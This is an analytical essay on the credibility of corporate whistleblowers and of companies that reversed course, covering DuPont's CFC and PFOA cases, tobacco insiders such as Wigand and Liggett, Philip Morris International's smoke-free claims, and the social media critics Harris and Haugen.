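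Congress also limited HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs but still contain chlorine. DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with them, and a spokesman urged Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could already replace CFCs. His skepticism was partly right for refrigeration, but electronics companies soon found ways to clean circuit boards with water, or to avoid cleaning them, without waiting for a DuPont product. Congress seems to have been sensible to accept DuPont's help in ending CFCs without letting it choose the replacements.

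Campaigners were harsher. The Multinational Monitor (1991) attacked DuPont's green advertising by calling the company the largest corporate polluter in the United States, with 348 million pounds of reported discharges in 1989. This was a fair reply to advertising about the company's general virtue, but it had no bearing on whether DuPont was right about CFCs. Greenpeace made the more relevant objection that DuPont's 1992 promise to stop selling CFCs covered only developed countries. The gases reach the same stratosphere wherever people release them, so continuing to sell them elsewhere was hard to reconcile with the company's stated reason for stopping.

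### Glenn Evers and the coated paper

Glenn Evers worked at DuPont for 22 years and called himself a "company man". In November 2005 he appeared with the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, to talk about Zonyl, a coating that stops grease from soaking through food packaging. Zonyl can break down into PFOA, a chemical that stays in human blood for years and has caused cancer in laboratory animals.

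Evers's best evidence was a 1987 memo. According to the Environmental Working Group's *Study Results Show Company Found Safer Ways to Coat Food Packaging* (2005), a DuPont chemist had found that one version of Zonyl could get into food at more than three times the federal limit, while two alternatives did so at half the limit. Evers said he told the chemist and the chemist's superior that it would be unethical to keep selling the product, and that both assured him they were dealing with it. He said the company then shelved the alternatives and kept making Zonyl.

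DuPont replied that Evers had little direct involvement in the matter. According to *Food Wrapping Under Scrutiny*, it told Attkisson that it had always complied with federal rules, that its tests showed the coating was safe, and that it had no obligation to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about them. In these replies, DuPont disputed what the result meant and whether the company had to report it, but didn't deny the result.

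DuPont and Evers also disagreed about why he had left. In ABC News' *Whistleblower Questions Safety of Food Packaging* (2005), DuPont said he lost his job in a 2002 restructuring. Evers was suing the company, claiming it had pushed him out for raising ethical concerns, and had also worked as an expert witness against it. Unlike the GE engineers, he did not give up his job to speak, and he had a grievance and a financial interest in being believed.

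These motives are a reason to be cautious about conversations that only Evers described, and about his allegation that DuPont blended substandard batches into better ones. But they cannot explain the memo, which a colleague wrote fifteen years before Evers lost his job.

Regulators did not immediately agree with Evers. The FDA told Attkisson that it considered the coating safe when used properly, and that Zonyl coming off the paper "should not be equated to PFOA exposure". In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA charges that it had concealed what it knew about PFOA, but the EPA had brought that case before Evers went public. In 2016, after environmental groups petitioned it, the FDA withdrew its approval of three coatings from this chemical family because newer evidence no longer supported their safety. In 2024 it announced that manufacturers had stopped selling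 such grease-proofing chemicals for food packaging in the United States. The FDA thus came to share his concern about the coatings, but it did not rule on whether DuPont had hidden anything.

Evers did not think a company had to be selfless to act correctly. DuPont's competitor 3M abandoned a related business, worth $150 million a year, after finding that its chemicals accumulated in blood. In testimony to Congress, Evers (2019) attributed 3M's decision to poor expected profits and the threat of lawsuits, but still said 3M "did the right thing". DuPont sold its own coatings to 3M's former customers. As with CFCs, DuPont had known of possible substitutes for years, but this time it faced no imminent ban that would give it a reason to switch.

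### Robert Bilott, who had defended chemical companies

Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had spent eight years on the industry's side, contributed much to the EPA's case against DuPont. He worked for Taft Stettinius & Hollister, an Ohio firm that defended large companies, and had sometimes worked alongside DuPont's lawyers. In 1998 a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill asked Bilott for help. The farmer's neighbors had been friends of Bilott's grandmother. Bilott sued DuPont the next year.

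A court ordered DuPont to hand over its files, and Bilott read more than 110,000 pages of them. Rich (2016) reports that they showed decades of private research on PFOA. In 1991, for example, DuPont found the chemical in a local water supply at three times the company's own safety limit and did not tell the public. In March 2001 Bilott sent regulators a 972-page letter with 136 exhibits. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving the government his findings, and the court refused.

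Rich thinks the accusations were especially damning because they came on the letterhead of a corporate defense firm. That fits the experiments in which speakers gained credibility by going against their background, but it is a journalist's judgment, and the exhibits alone may have convinced regulators. Bilott's past probably helped him more by improving his evidence. Super Lawyers' *Fighting 'Forever Chemicals'* notes that he knew how chemical companies worked and what to look for.

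Bilott lost his old practice when he changed sides, and he never represented a corporate client again. But when DuPont settled a lawsuit brought on behalf of 70,000 people in 2004, his legal team received $21.7 million in fees. A critic could reasonably say that a lawyer who stands to earn so much will find a danger whether or not there is one.

The settlement was a good answer to that criticism. Independent scientists would study whether PFOA was linked to disease, and if they found no link, Bilott's clients could not sue for their injuries and his firm would have to absorb years of expenses. A lawyer who thought the danger was invented would have had good reason to avoid such terms. Nearly 70,000 people gave blood, and DuPont paid $33 million for the research. Beginning in December 2011, the scientists reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular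 cancer.

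## Tobacco: scientists who left, a company that settled and a company that says it wants to end smoking

Robert Bilott supported his accusations with DuPont's own files, so nobody had to rely on the word of a highly paid lawyer. In the 1990s, the cigarette companies' internal files similarly supported the claims of three scientists and one small manufacturer that turned against the tobacco industry.

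These insiders did not have to persuade anyone that smoking is dangerous, because the U.S. Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that it causes lung cancer in men and in 1988 that nicotine is addictive. It was still unclear how much the companies knew. Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* records that the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. If they had long known otherwise, smokers and the states that paid smokers' medical bills would have a much stronger case against the companies in court.

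### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

PBS describes Jeffrey Wigand as the highest-level whistleblower ever from the tobacco industry. A biochemist, he ran research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette maker, from January 1989. He earned more than $300,000 a year and said he had expected to develop a less harmful cigarette. In March 1993 the company fired him, citing poor performance and communication skills. Wigand blamed a quarrel with Thomas Sandefur, the company's new chief executive, over a flavoring called coumarin.

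Wigand told his story on the CBS program *60 Minutes* on February 4, 1996. Senator Lautenberg (1996) put the transcript into the Congressional Record in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*. The table compares Wigand's main charges with evidence from other sources.

| What Wigand said | Evidence from elsewhere | What that evidence left open |
|---|---|---|
| Executives had long known that nicotine is addictive | In 1963 the company's general counsel wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug" | Whether Sandefur lied to Congress in 1994 |
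| The company used ammonia to help smokers absorb nicotine faster | Its manual for tobacco blenders described the process | How much difference this made to smokers |
| A company lawyer cut discussion of safer cigarettes from the minutes of a meeting | In 1985 the same lawyer had proposed removing some biological research from the files as "deadwood" | What the scientists said at that meeting |
| The company kept coumarin in pipe tobacco to protect sales | Company documents showed coumarin in one brand until at least 1992 | Why executives kept it, and whether it harms people |

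Wigand's claim about coumarin's effects had weaker support. He called it a lung-specific carcinogen, but the evidence of cancer came from animals, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer later decided it could not classify coumarin as a cause of cancer in humans.

His accusation of perjury also went further than anyone could prove. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reports that he testified in a sealed deposition, leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*, that Sandefur had lied to Congress about nicotine, and that company lawyers denied it. The Justice Department investigated the seven executives but never charged any of them with perjury. They had sworn only to what they believed, and a colleague's memo from thirty years earlier could not prove that they believed otherwise.

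#### What he lost and who paid him

Wigand stayed on instead of resigning in protest when Sandefur rejected the safer cigarette, and he admitted to *60 Minutes* that he "took the money". The company later fired him, which gave him a grievance.

He nevertheless suffered for speaking out. Some months after firing him, Brown & Williamson sued him for discussing his severance package and cut off his severance pay and his family's health benefits, although one of his daughters needed expensive daily care. It restored the benefits only when he signed a stricter confidentiality agreement. He therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet by November 1995, when he testified for Mississippi in its lawsuit against the industry. A Kentucky court had also ordered him not to reveal company secrets, so he risked jail by testifying. He was by then teaching at a high school for about a tenth of his old salary,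 and his marriage soon ended.

A grudge could explain why Wigand accepted those losses more easily than a desire for money alone could. He did receive money from others, however. Before his main interview, CBS had given him $12,000 to interpret another company's documents. *A Life Seriously Damaged by Smoking* (Kralev, 2010) reports that the network also covered his legal bills, and that Brown & Williamson's lawsuit against him ended in June 1997 as a condition of the industry's proposed settlement with the states. Later, a foundation called Smoke Free Kids paid him $125,000 a year while he appeared in tobacco cases as an unpaid witness. The West Virginia Record's *'Insider' Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness* reports that cigarette makers asked a judge to let them see the foundation's records. They had a fair reason to ask, since a salary that depends on being a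 famous critic may affect later testimony. But Wigand had made his main charges years earlier, while earning a teacher's salary.

#### The dossier

Brown & Williamson hired lawyers, private investigators and a public relations consultant to discredit Jeffrey Wigand. They produced a dossier of about 500 pages and gave it to journalists. In it, they accused him of crimes, false insurance claims and lies on his résumé.

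The *Wall Street Journal* checked the main charges against Wigand before publishing them. On February 1, 1996, it reported that many of the serious ones rested on "scant or contradictory evidence" and that some were plainly false, including the claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. History on Trial, a site on films about history, says the press quickly dismissed the dossier. The reporter Marie Brenner told Vanity Fair that the campaign was meant to draw attention to "who Wigand was rather than what he knew".

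If the dossier had shown that Wigand habitually lied, people would have had good reason to doubt his accounts of private conversations with Sandefur, but no new reason to doubt the 1963 memo. The *Journal*'s check therefore mattered most for the charges that nobody else could confirm.

Such a campaign is weak evidence that the whistleblower was right, because a company that thought a former executive was lying would also want to expose him. The false charges are stronger evidence, since they suggest that Brown & Williamson did not much care whether its accusations were accurate.

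No pollster seems to have measured public trust in Wigand before and after the dossier, but the indirect signs are favorable. State lawyers continued to rely on him, the federal government called him as a witness in its racketeering case against the industry, and in 1999 Disney released *The Insider*, which portrayed him as a hero. The film is better evidence of his fame than of whether audiences believed any particular claim.

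### How stolen documents supported him

Much of the evidence in the table's second column came from Merrill Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. He secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's confidential files. In 1994 a set of the copies reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, whose team published an analysis of them in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in July 1995.

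Williams was a less credible witness than Wigand. He had broken his duty to his employer's client, and he had asked for money after heart surgery that he blamed partly on the stress of reading the files. A lawyer working for Mississippi later helped him buy a house. But readers of the documents didn't have to trust Williams, because executives, lawyers and scientists at the company had written them long before he copied them. Brown & Williamson helped show that the documents were genuine when it sued the university, unsuccessfully, to get them back, because it had to argue that they were its property.

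A motive matters only if it makes a false warning more likely. Resentment might have led Wigand to invent or exaggerate a conversation from 1990, but it can't explain why the company's general counsel wrote that nicotine is addictive 26 years before Wigand joined. The lawyer was writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to make the product look worse than he thought it was. In this respect an internal memo can be better evidence than a public confession, even one that does the confessor great harm, because the confessor knows that outsiders are listening.

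Documents can still mislead, because one employee's opinion may not have been the company's and whoever chooses the pages can leave out contrary ones. But anyone who wants to discount a document for these reasons has to dispute its meaning or find the missing pages, and attacking the leaker's character doesn't help with either.

Wigand in turn made the documents more useful. Many of them dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so a company could say that its views had changed. He could testify about what executives said from 1989 to 1993, explain technical terms to a jury and answer questions under cross-examination.

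### Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele suffered less for speaking out, and their main claim was narrower. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, hired the two psychologists in the early 1980s to study how nicotine affects behavior. The company hoped to find a substitute with the same effect on the brain but less effect on the heart. In their laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, rats pressed a lever more for nicotine, delivered into the bloodstream through a tube, than for salt water.

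The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted their paper in 1983. Its editor said Philip Morris then forced DeNoble to withdraw it, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. Experts told the newspaper that nobody had yet published a comparable study and that this one would have added a good deal to what scientists knew about nicotine addiction. Philip Morris closed the laboratory in 1984. The two men were bound by confidentiality agreements and said little in public about the work for a decade.

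In the spring of 1994, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed the study at a hearing, and Representative Henry Waxman released it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results. Waxman then got the company's chief executive to agree to release the scientists from their agreements. DeNoble testified on April 28. He later gave the FDA an affidavit, advised Vice President Gore on a proposed tobacco settlement and helped local health departments with rules on smoking.

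DeNoble and Mele had the company's permission to testify, so they did not risk a lawsuit as Wigand did, and their testimony is weaker evidence of sincerity. But their account depended little on their sincerity, because the dated manuscript existed and the editor, who had never worked for Philip Morris, confirmed its withdrawal. Without that support, the two scientists would have been weaker witnesses, since they had shared a laboratory and both lost it at the same time.

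Philip Morris had a better argument about what the experiment meant. Scientists use this kind of test to see whether a drug has the potential for abuse, and a rat that works for nicotine does not by itself prove that people become addicted. But that was a reason to publish the paper and dispute its interpretation. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the major companies in the racketeering case. She found that they had known for decades that nicotine was addictive, publicly denied it and concealed research, including DeNoble's.

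Other documents also contradicted the industry's account of how nicotine relates to tar. In March 1994 a Lorillard executive had testified that nicotine levels simply follow tar levels. A statement in the Congressional Record (1995) described Philip Morris research aimed at breaking that link. Research at one company does not prove that another manipulated its cigarettes, but it did show that nicotine levels do not have to follow tar levels.

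### Liggett changes sides

Liggett was the smallest of the five leading American cigarette makers, with less than 2% of the market. Its chairman was one of the seven executives who denied in 1994 that nicotine was addictive. In March 1996 it became the first cigarette company to settle with states suing the industry. A second, much broader settlement followed on March 20, 1997.

The New York Times' *Cigarette Maker Admits That Smoking Can Cause Cancer* (1997) describes the second deal. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had aimed some of its marketing at minors. It agreed to hand over documents, let its employees testify and help the states sue its competitors. It also agreed to pay the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years, plus up to $25 million.

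#### What Liggett gained

Bennett LeBow, who controlled Liggett through its parent company, Brooke Group, had little choice but to settle. PBS reports that in 1996 Liggett was running out of money, and that he expected it to go bankrupt if even one of the five states then suing won its case. He was also trying to take control of the board of RJR Nabisco, a much larger cigarette maker, and the first settlement could have protected a company that merged with Liggett. His attempt to take over the board failed. By March 1997, according to Frontline's *1997*, he was "getting desperate to cut a deal".

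The payments were small. Liggett had made about $8 million in profit the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*, so a quarter of its profits would be about $2 million a year. In return, the states protected Liggett from their lawsuits. They also promised in the agreement (Law Insider's *Exhibit 10.35*) not to offer any other defendant the same financial terms. Liggett could also keep selling a product it now admitted was dangerous, as Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997) pointed out.

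Liggett's greatest financial advantage came later, from the national settlement of November 1998. The four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Liggett joined but owed nothing on its cigarettes unless its market share rose above roughly 1.65%, so it could charge less than its larger competitors for a similar product. Liggett profited from its reversal, as DuPont did when it gave up CFCs, but unlike DuPont it kept making the harmful product.

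The protection did not stop individual smokers from suing, and in 2013 Liggett agreed to pay $110 million to settle thousands of cases in Florida.

#### The admission and the documents

Arizona's attorney general said that Liggett was "turning state's evidence", according to The Irish Times' *Tobacco group breaks ranks*. The comparison also shows why people might distrust Liggett, since a suspect who gets a lighter sentence for testifying has a reason to exaggerate what the other suspects did. The Supreme Court had made a similar point in the cocaine case, where it refused to give a man's claims about his supplier extra weight just because he had admitted his own guilt.

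Liggett's admission was weak evidence about smoking and health. The states demanded it as a condition of a deal that kept the company in business, so LeBow would probably have signed it whatever he believed. The Times reported an accusation that he was reversing his earlier sworn testimony. The medical evidence was already overwhelming without the admission. It mattered because jurors would now hear a cigarette company admit what the other companies still disputed.

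The documents mattered more to the states. Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, said in her office's *Precedent setting tobacco settlement announced* that they would break the industry's "code of silence". The documents included records of meetings at which the companies' lawyers had planned a joint defense. The other companies argued that these records were confidential legal communications and went to court to block their release, so judges had to examine them and decide whether the companies had used their lawyers to hide fraud.

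Liggett feared bankruptcy in 1997 and had a clear interest in making its competitors look guiltier than itself. That could have affected which papers it chose to hand over, but not what lawyers had written in them years before. The agreement limited the risk of selective disclosure by requiring Liggett to provide all its relevant documents, and opponents could compare Liggett's copies with their own. By the late 1990s lawsuits, above all Minnesota's, had forced the other companies to produce tens of millions of pages, so the case against the industry soon stopped depending on Liggett. The public can now search millions of the industry's documents online.

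Before a 1998 congressional hearing, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* printed the executives' 1994 testimony beside passages from the industry's documents, so readers could judge the contradiction without forming an opinion of LeBow.

#### Whether LeBow did more than he had to

A paper in the files of the Clinton White House's Domestic Policy Council argues that LeBow went well beyond what the settlements required. In June 1997 he supported a Massachusetts law that would make cigarette companies disclose their ingredients, which the rest of the industry opposed. In July he testified for flight attendants who were suing the industry over secondhand smoke, in a case Liggett had not settled. He was the first tobacco executive to testify that smoking causes disease and is addictive, according to the paper.

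These acts are better evidence of sincerity than the settlement, because testifying for people who were suing Liggett could have cost it money. They are still not decisive, since Congress was considering a national tobacco deal at the time and a company that hoped for lenient treatment had a reason to look helpful.

Juries did not excuse Liggett. CNN Money's *Tobacco a done deal* (1998) reports that LeBow told a Florida jury in a smokers' class action that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease. In 2000 that jury ordered Liggett to pay $790 million in punitive damages, a small part of a $145 billion award that Florida's courts later threw out. The jurors may well have believed him and still thought his company should pay for what it had done.

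### Philip Morris International and the end of smoking

Philip Morris International (PMI) has sold Marlboro and other cigarettes outside the United States as a separate company since 2008. In 2016 it announced that it wanted to replace cigarettes with products that do not burn tobacco. Its main ones are IQOS, a device that heats tobacco, and ZYN, a nicotine pouch that users put under the lip. Burning tobacco releases most of the toxic chemicals that make cigarettes deadly, so a smoker who switches completely should inhale far fewer of them.

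Philip Morris International (PMI) warns about cigarettes while it continues to sell them. It had about 23% of the world's cigarette market outside China in 2025, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International*. The company has published figures that outsiders can use to check how far it has moved away from cigarettes.

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes shipped | 813 billion | 629 billion | 607 billion |
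| Smoke-free share of revenue | under 3% | 24% | 41.5% |

Philip Morris International (2026) reported smoke-free revenue of $16.9 billion in 2025, out of $40.6 billion in total. But cigarettes still made up 77% of the units it shipped. Cigarette shipments fell by only 1.5% that year, while revenue from cigarettes and other burned tobacco rose by 2.5%, mainly because of higher prices. The company forecast that cigarette shipments would fall by around 3% in 2026.

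The latest results, for the third quarter of 2026, are also mixed. El Plural's *Philip Morris supera los 11.400 millones en ingresos* (2026) reports record revenue of more than $11.4 billion, with over 40% from smoke-free products. Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing* points out that revenue from burned tobacco grew by 6.4%, faster than the 4.1% for smoke-free products.

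#### What the figures say about its sincerity

The company ships 206 billion fewer cigarettes a year than in 2016, which is a real change, though people were smoking less in many countries anyway. A company that only wanted a profitable second product would also have promoted IQOS, raised cigarette prices and reported a growing smoke-free share of revenue, so the revenue figures can't show whether this company wants to end smoking. The number of cigarettes it sells is a better test, especially when compared with the number it would have sold without the promise.

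In 2020 PMI set an "aspirational" target of shipping no more than 550 billion cigarettes in 2025. *Analysis of Philip Morris International's aspirational target* applied three statistical models to shipment data from 2008 to 2023 and found that the company would have met the target if the existing trend had continued, but that the decline then stalled. The University of Bath's *Cigarette shipment data casts doubts on tobacco industry claims of transformation* therefore calls the target conservative. PMI missed it by about 57 billion cigarettes, or 10%.

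The stall is partly due to a low starting point, because shipments dropped unusually sharply in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted travel and sales. But PMI set its target that same year, so this does not excuse falling short of it.

*PMI's 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk 'smoke-free world' rhetoric* (Edwards and Hoek, 2026) presents the results as evidence against the company's claims. PMI usually answers that if it alone stopped selling cigarettes, smokers would buy them from its competitors. This is probably true of most smokers, but it does not explain why PMI would oppose measures that apply to every company, such as higher cigarette taxes. A firm that wanted to leave the market and worried only about its rivals should welcome such measures.

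### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017, PMI promised the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World about $80 million a year for twelve years to fund research on ending smoking. The foundation's founder, Derek Yach, had changed sides himself. As a senior official at the World Health Organization (WHO), he had helped create the international treaty on tobacco control. He said the old methods were working too slowly for the world's billion smokers and the foundation would be independent of PMI.

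His history did not persuade the WHO, his former employer. About two weeks later it announced that it "will not partner with the Foundation", and urged governments and the public health community to do the same. It cited a conflict of interest and the treaty, which requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. It also said that PMI opposed policies known to reduce smoking, which a company committed to a smoke-free world would support. In January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health said they would not take the foundation's money.

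The WHO had reason to be wary. In 1954 American cigarette companies had published a statement that called people's health their "basic responsibility" and promised to fund independent research. They then spent decades using the research body they created to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The foundation also closely matched the kind of corporate gift that worked least well in the experiments on companies with bad reputations, a donation to a cause close to the harm the company's business causes.

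The foundation's early spending strengthened these doubts. Legg and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2019 that PMI was its only donor, and that in 2018 it spent about $7.6 million on communications and $6.5 million on research grants. But the foundation also funded an index that could reflect badly on PMI. The index ranked tobacco companies on their progress, and Edwards and Hoek note that phasing out high-risk products was one of its core measures. PMI's recent cigarette sales make its progress on that measure look poor.

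PMI later cut its annual pledge to $35 million, and Yach left in 2021. In 2023 the foundation ended its funding agreement with PMI, received a final payment of $122.5 million and said it would take no more money from the industry. It appointed Clifford Douglas, a lawyer who had spent decades fighting tobacco companies, as its head. In May 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

A final payment is better for independence than an annual one, because PMI can no longer threaten to withhold next year's money. But the money still came from PMI, and many tobacco control groups continued to keep their distance. The new name is the least persuasive part of the change, because it makes the organization's history harder for a casual reader to find.

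### Who trusts the company's research

No independent survey seems to have tracked public trust in PMI from before its 2016 announcement to the present. Philip Morris International's *PMI Calls for Science-Based Discourse on Smoke-Free Alternatives* reports that 79% of respondents in the company's own polling agreed that adults who would otherwise keep smoking should have access to, and accurate information about, smoke-free alternatives. That doesn't measure trust in PMI, since someone could agree without trusting the company.

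Henriksen and Fortmann (2002) showed advertisements to 218 Californian students, some of whom saw Philip Morris's messages about its charitable work or about preventing youth smoking. Students who knew that Philip Morris made cigarettes rated its advertisements less favorably than students who did not know. Students also rated the messages about youth smoking less favorably than those about charity. The advertisements came from the American parent company of Philip Morris International, fourteen years before Philip Morris International announced its goal of ending smoking, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how people see the company now.

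Professionals have shown their distrust mainly through rules. In 2013 the *BMJ* and three related journals stopped considering research funded by the tobacco industry. Doctors seem to discount company-funded medical research even without such rules. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. The physicians were less willing to prescribe a drug when a pharmaceutical company had funded its trial, whether the trial was good or bad. Tobacco companies have a worse history with research, so doctors probably discount their studies more, but the experiment did not test that.

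#### The case against a boycott

Some researchers who favor harm reduction, the policy of moving smokers to less dangerous products, think this distrust leads to deaths. A finding can be true no matter who paid for it. If heated tobacco or nicotine pouches are much less harmful than cigarettes, smokers who don't hear or believe this may keep smoking and die from it.

Hughes, Fagerström and colleagues (2019) defended cooperation in *Why we work with the tobacco industry*. One of them, Jack Henningfield, was a government expert on addiction when he commented in 1994 on the suppression of DeNoble's paper, and he later consulted for nicotine companies. His critics can point to the consulting fees, but he did not need the industry to make his name as an expert on nicotine, and the strength of the argument that less harmful products could save lives does not depend on who makes it.

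Steinberg and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,020 American physicians and found that about 80% strongly agreed that nicotine directly contributes to cancer. Most experts blame smokers' cancers mainly on other substances in the smoke. The survey shows that the people smokers ask for advice can disbelieve a claim that is broadly right and convenient for PMI, though it doesn't show that distrust of tobacco companies caused the mistake.

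Without company research, there would be very little evidence on heated tobacco. A 2022 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, found 11 randomized trials, all funded by tobacco companies. The trials indicated that people who switched to heated tobacco took in fewer harmful chemicals than people who continued to smoke. None tested whether the products help people quit cigarettes. The review also found that cigarette sales in Japan fell faster after heated tobacco was introduced, a finding outsiders can check against sales data.

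The suppression of DeNoble's paper is the strongest reason for caution. As far as anyone has shown, his experiment was sound, and Philip Morris kept the paper out of print because of its results. A reader who sees only the studies a company chose to publish can be misled even if each one is accurate. The value of a favorable result therefore depends on whether the company would also have published an unfavorable one.

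That is a reason to discount the research, but not to refuse to read it. Companies can register trials publicly before they start, so that missing results are noticeable, and give outside scientists the raw data. A journal that refuses all tobacco-funded papers gives up the chance to demand both. Its ban does deny the industry the prestige of a respected journal, which cigarette companies have misused before, and little research is lost where independent scientists are already doing the same work. But independent scientists were mostly not doing that work on heated tobacco, and the Cochrane reviewers called for trials that the industry does not fund.

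## Social media insiders who became critics, and the charge of self-serving repentance

By the time Jeffrey Wigand spoke out, doctors had known for decades that cigarettes kill. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so the former employees who warn about it have more to prove. Many of them also left the industry with money, contacts and a good reputation, and critics have accused them of turning repentance into a second career.

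### Tristan Harris, who left Google to campaign

Tristan Harris joined Google in 2011, when it bought his start-up. Two years later he sent colleagues a presentation arguing that Google had a duty not to waste people's attention, and the company let him work on the problem as a "design ethicist". He left around the end of 2015. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (Harris, 2017), a talk at Stanford University, he argued that human brains are no match for the people who design apps to hold our attention. In 2018 he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative design.

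Harris gave up a well-paid job, but he had already sold a company, and Google does not seem to have punished him for leaving. His departure is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. The 2013 presentation is better evidence because he gave it while he still worked at Google, before his criticism could bring him fame or donations.

He mostly explains design tricks that anyone can look for on a phone, such as feeds that never end, and he released no secret files. His old job qualifies him to say what designers try to do, but much less to say how those designs affect teenagers' mental health or elections, which takes data on large numbers of users.

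### Frances Haugen, who left Facebook with its documents

Frances Haugen brought more evidence and took a greater risk. She joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on election misinformation and left in May 2021. She photographed internal documents one by one and gave them to Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* (Cadwalladr, 2026). *Frances Haugen* (Pascual, 2026) puts the number of documents at 21,000.

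The newspaper began publishing stories based on them that September. Haugen's lawyers also sent disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors. They alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions" on subjects including teenagers' mental health (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*).

Haugen gave up her job and risked a lawsuit for taking the documents. But she had made money on cryptocurrency, and Business Insider quotes her as saying that "for the foreseeable future, I'm fine". Her savings reduced the financial risk of speaking out, which makes her sacrifice weaker evidence of her sincerity. They also make it less likely that she spoke out because she needed money.

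Haugen also had the backing of Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay and a critic of large technology companies. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, citing Politico, reports that one of his organizations handled her press and government relations in Europe, and that he had given $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, the group that provided her lawyers. He also funded the Center for Humane Technology, whose head of public affairs was Haugen's spokesman.

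Haugen said she took money from Omidyar's groups only for travel and similar expenses. Greenwald, in a hostile account titled *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, stressed that donors including those groups were also paying the firm that ran her publicity. Both statements can be true. Omidyar's money helps explain why so many people heard Haugen, but not the contents of the documents, which Facebook's own staff wrote. Harris's organization and Haugen also shared a funder and a publicist, so they were not fully independent witnesses.

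#### What Facebook said about her

Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5, 2021. Good Morning America reported that within minutes, Facebook said in a statement that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports, and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Facebook added that she had admitted several times to not working on the subject in question.

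These attacks on her knowledge had some force against her account of what executives intended, but little against the research she had copied, because the people who wrote it had worked on the subject.

Facebook made a better reply about the research itself. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The girls were also reporting their own impressions, which cannot establish what caused their problems. Readers could check this reply against the slides whatever they thought of Haugen.

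The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has since also accused a far more senior insider of ignorance. Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told* reports that in September 2026 a Meta vice president told a New Mexico jury that Sheryl Sandberg, while chief operating officer, had criticized the company's handling of data because she did not understand it. She and Haugen may both have been mistaken, but calling critics ignorant whatever their rank does little to help listeners decide which of them to believe.

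### What legislators and courts did with the evidence

Senators from both parties seemed to support Haugen's call for regulation. The two who led the hearing later wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Haugen also gave evidence in Britain and to the European Parliament. Both passed laws on online platforms within two years, but had started work on them before she spoke, so her influence is hard to measure.

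*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' investigation of Meta to newspaper reports, beginning with the *Wall Street Journal*'s in 2021. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

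A federal trial over teenagers' addiction to social media followed in Oakland, California, in August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, led the testimony, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*. He told the jury that the company put profit and user numbers ahead of safety. Béjar was more senior than Haugen and had worked directly on users' safety. On the day she testified in 2021, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, survey results on what teenagers were experiencing on Instagram. He supplied some of the first-hand knowledge that Facebook said she lacked.

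About a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states and to add protections such as a hard cap on children's daily use. The settlement doesn't establish that the insiders were right, because Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, and a company might pay to avoid even a small chance of that. But $17 billion is more than 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which is a lot to pay if its lawyers thought the evidence was poor. The settlement is also hard to reconcile with Cadwalladr's statement, six weeks later, that there has been "no accountability".

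Insiders are not essential in court. In October 2026, Law360's *How A Cigar Box And An Expert On Lying Cost Meta $25B* described the methods of two lawyers who beat Meta in a trial about corporate deception. Their advice included not being afraid to use a specialist in abstract theory as the lead witness.

No published survey seems to have tracked public trust in Harris or Haugen, so the best available evidence is indirect and comes from these votes, verdicts and settlements.

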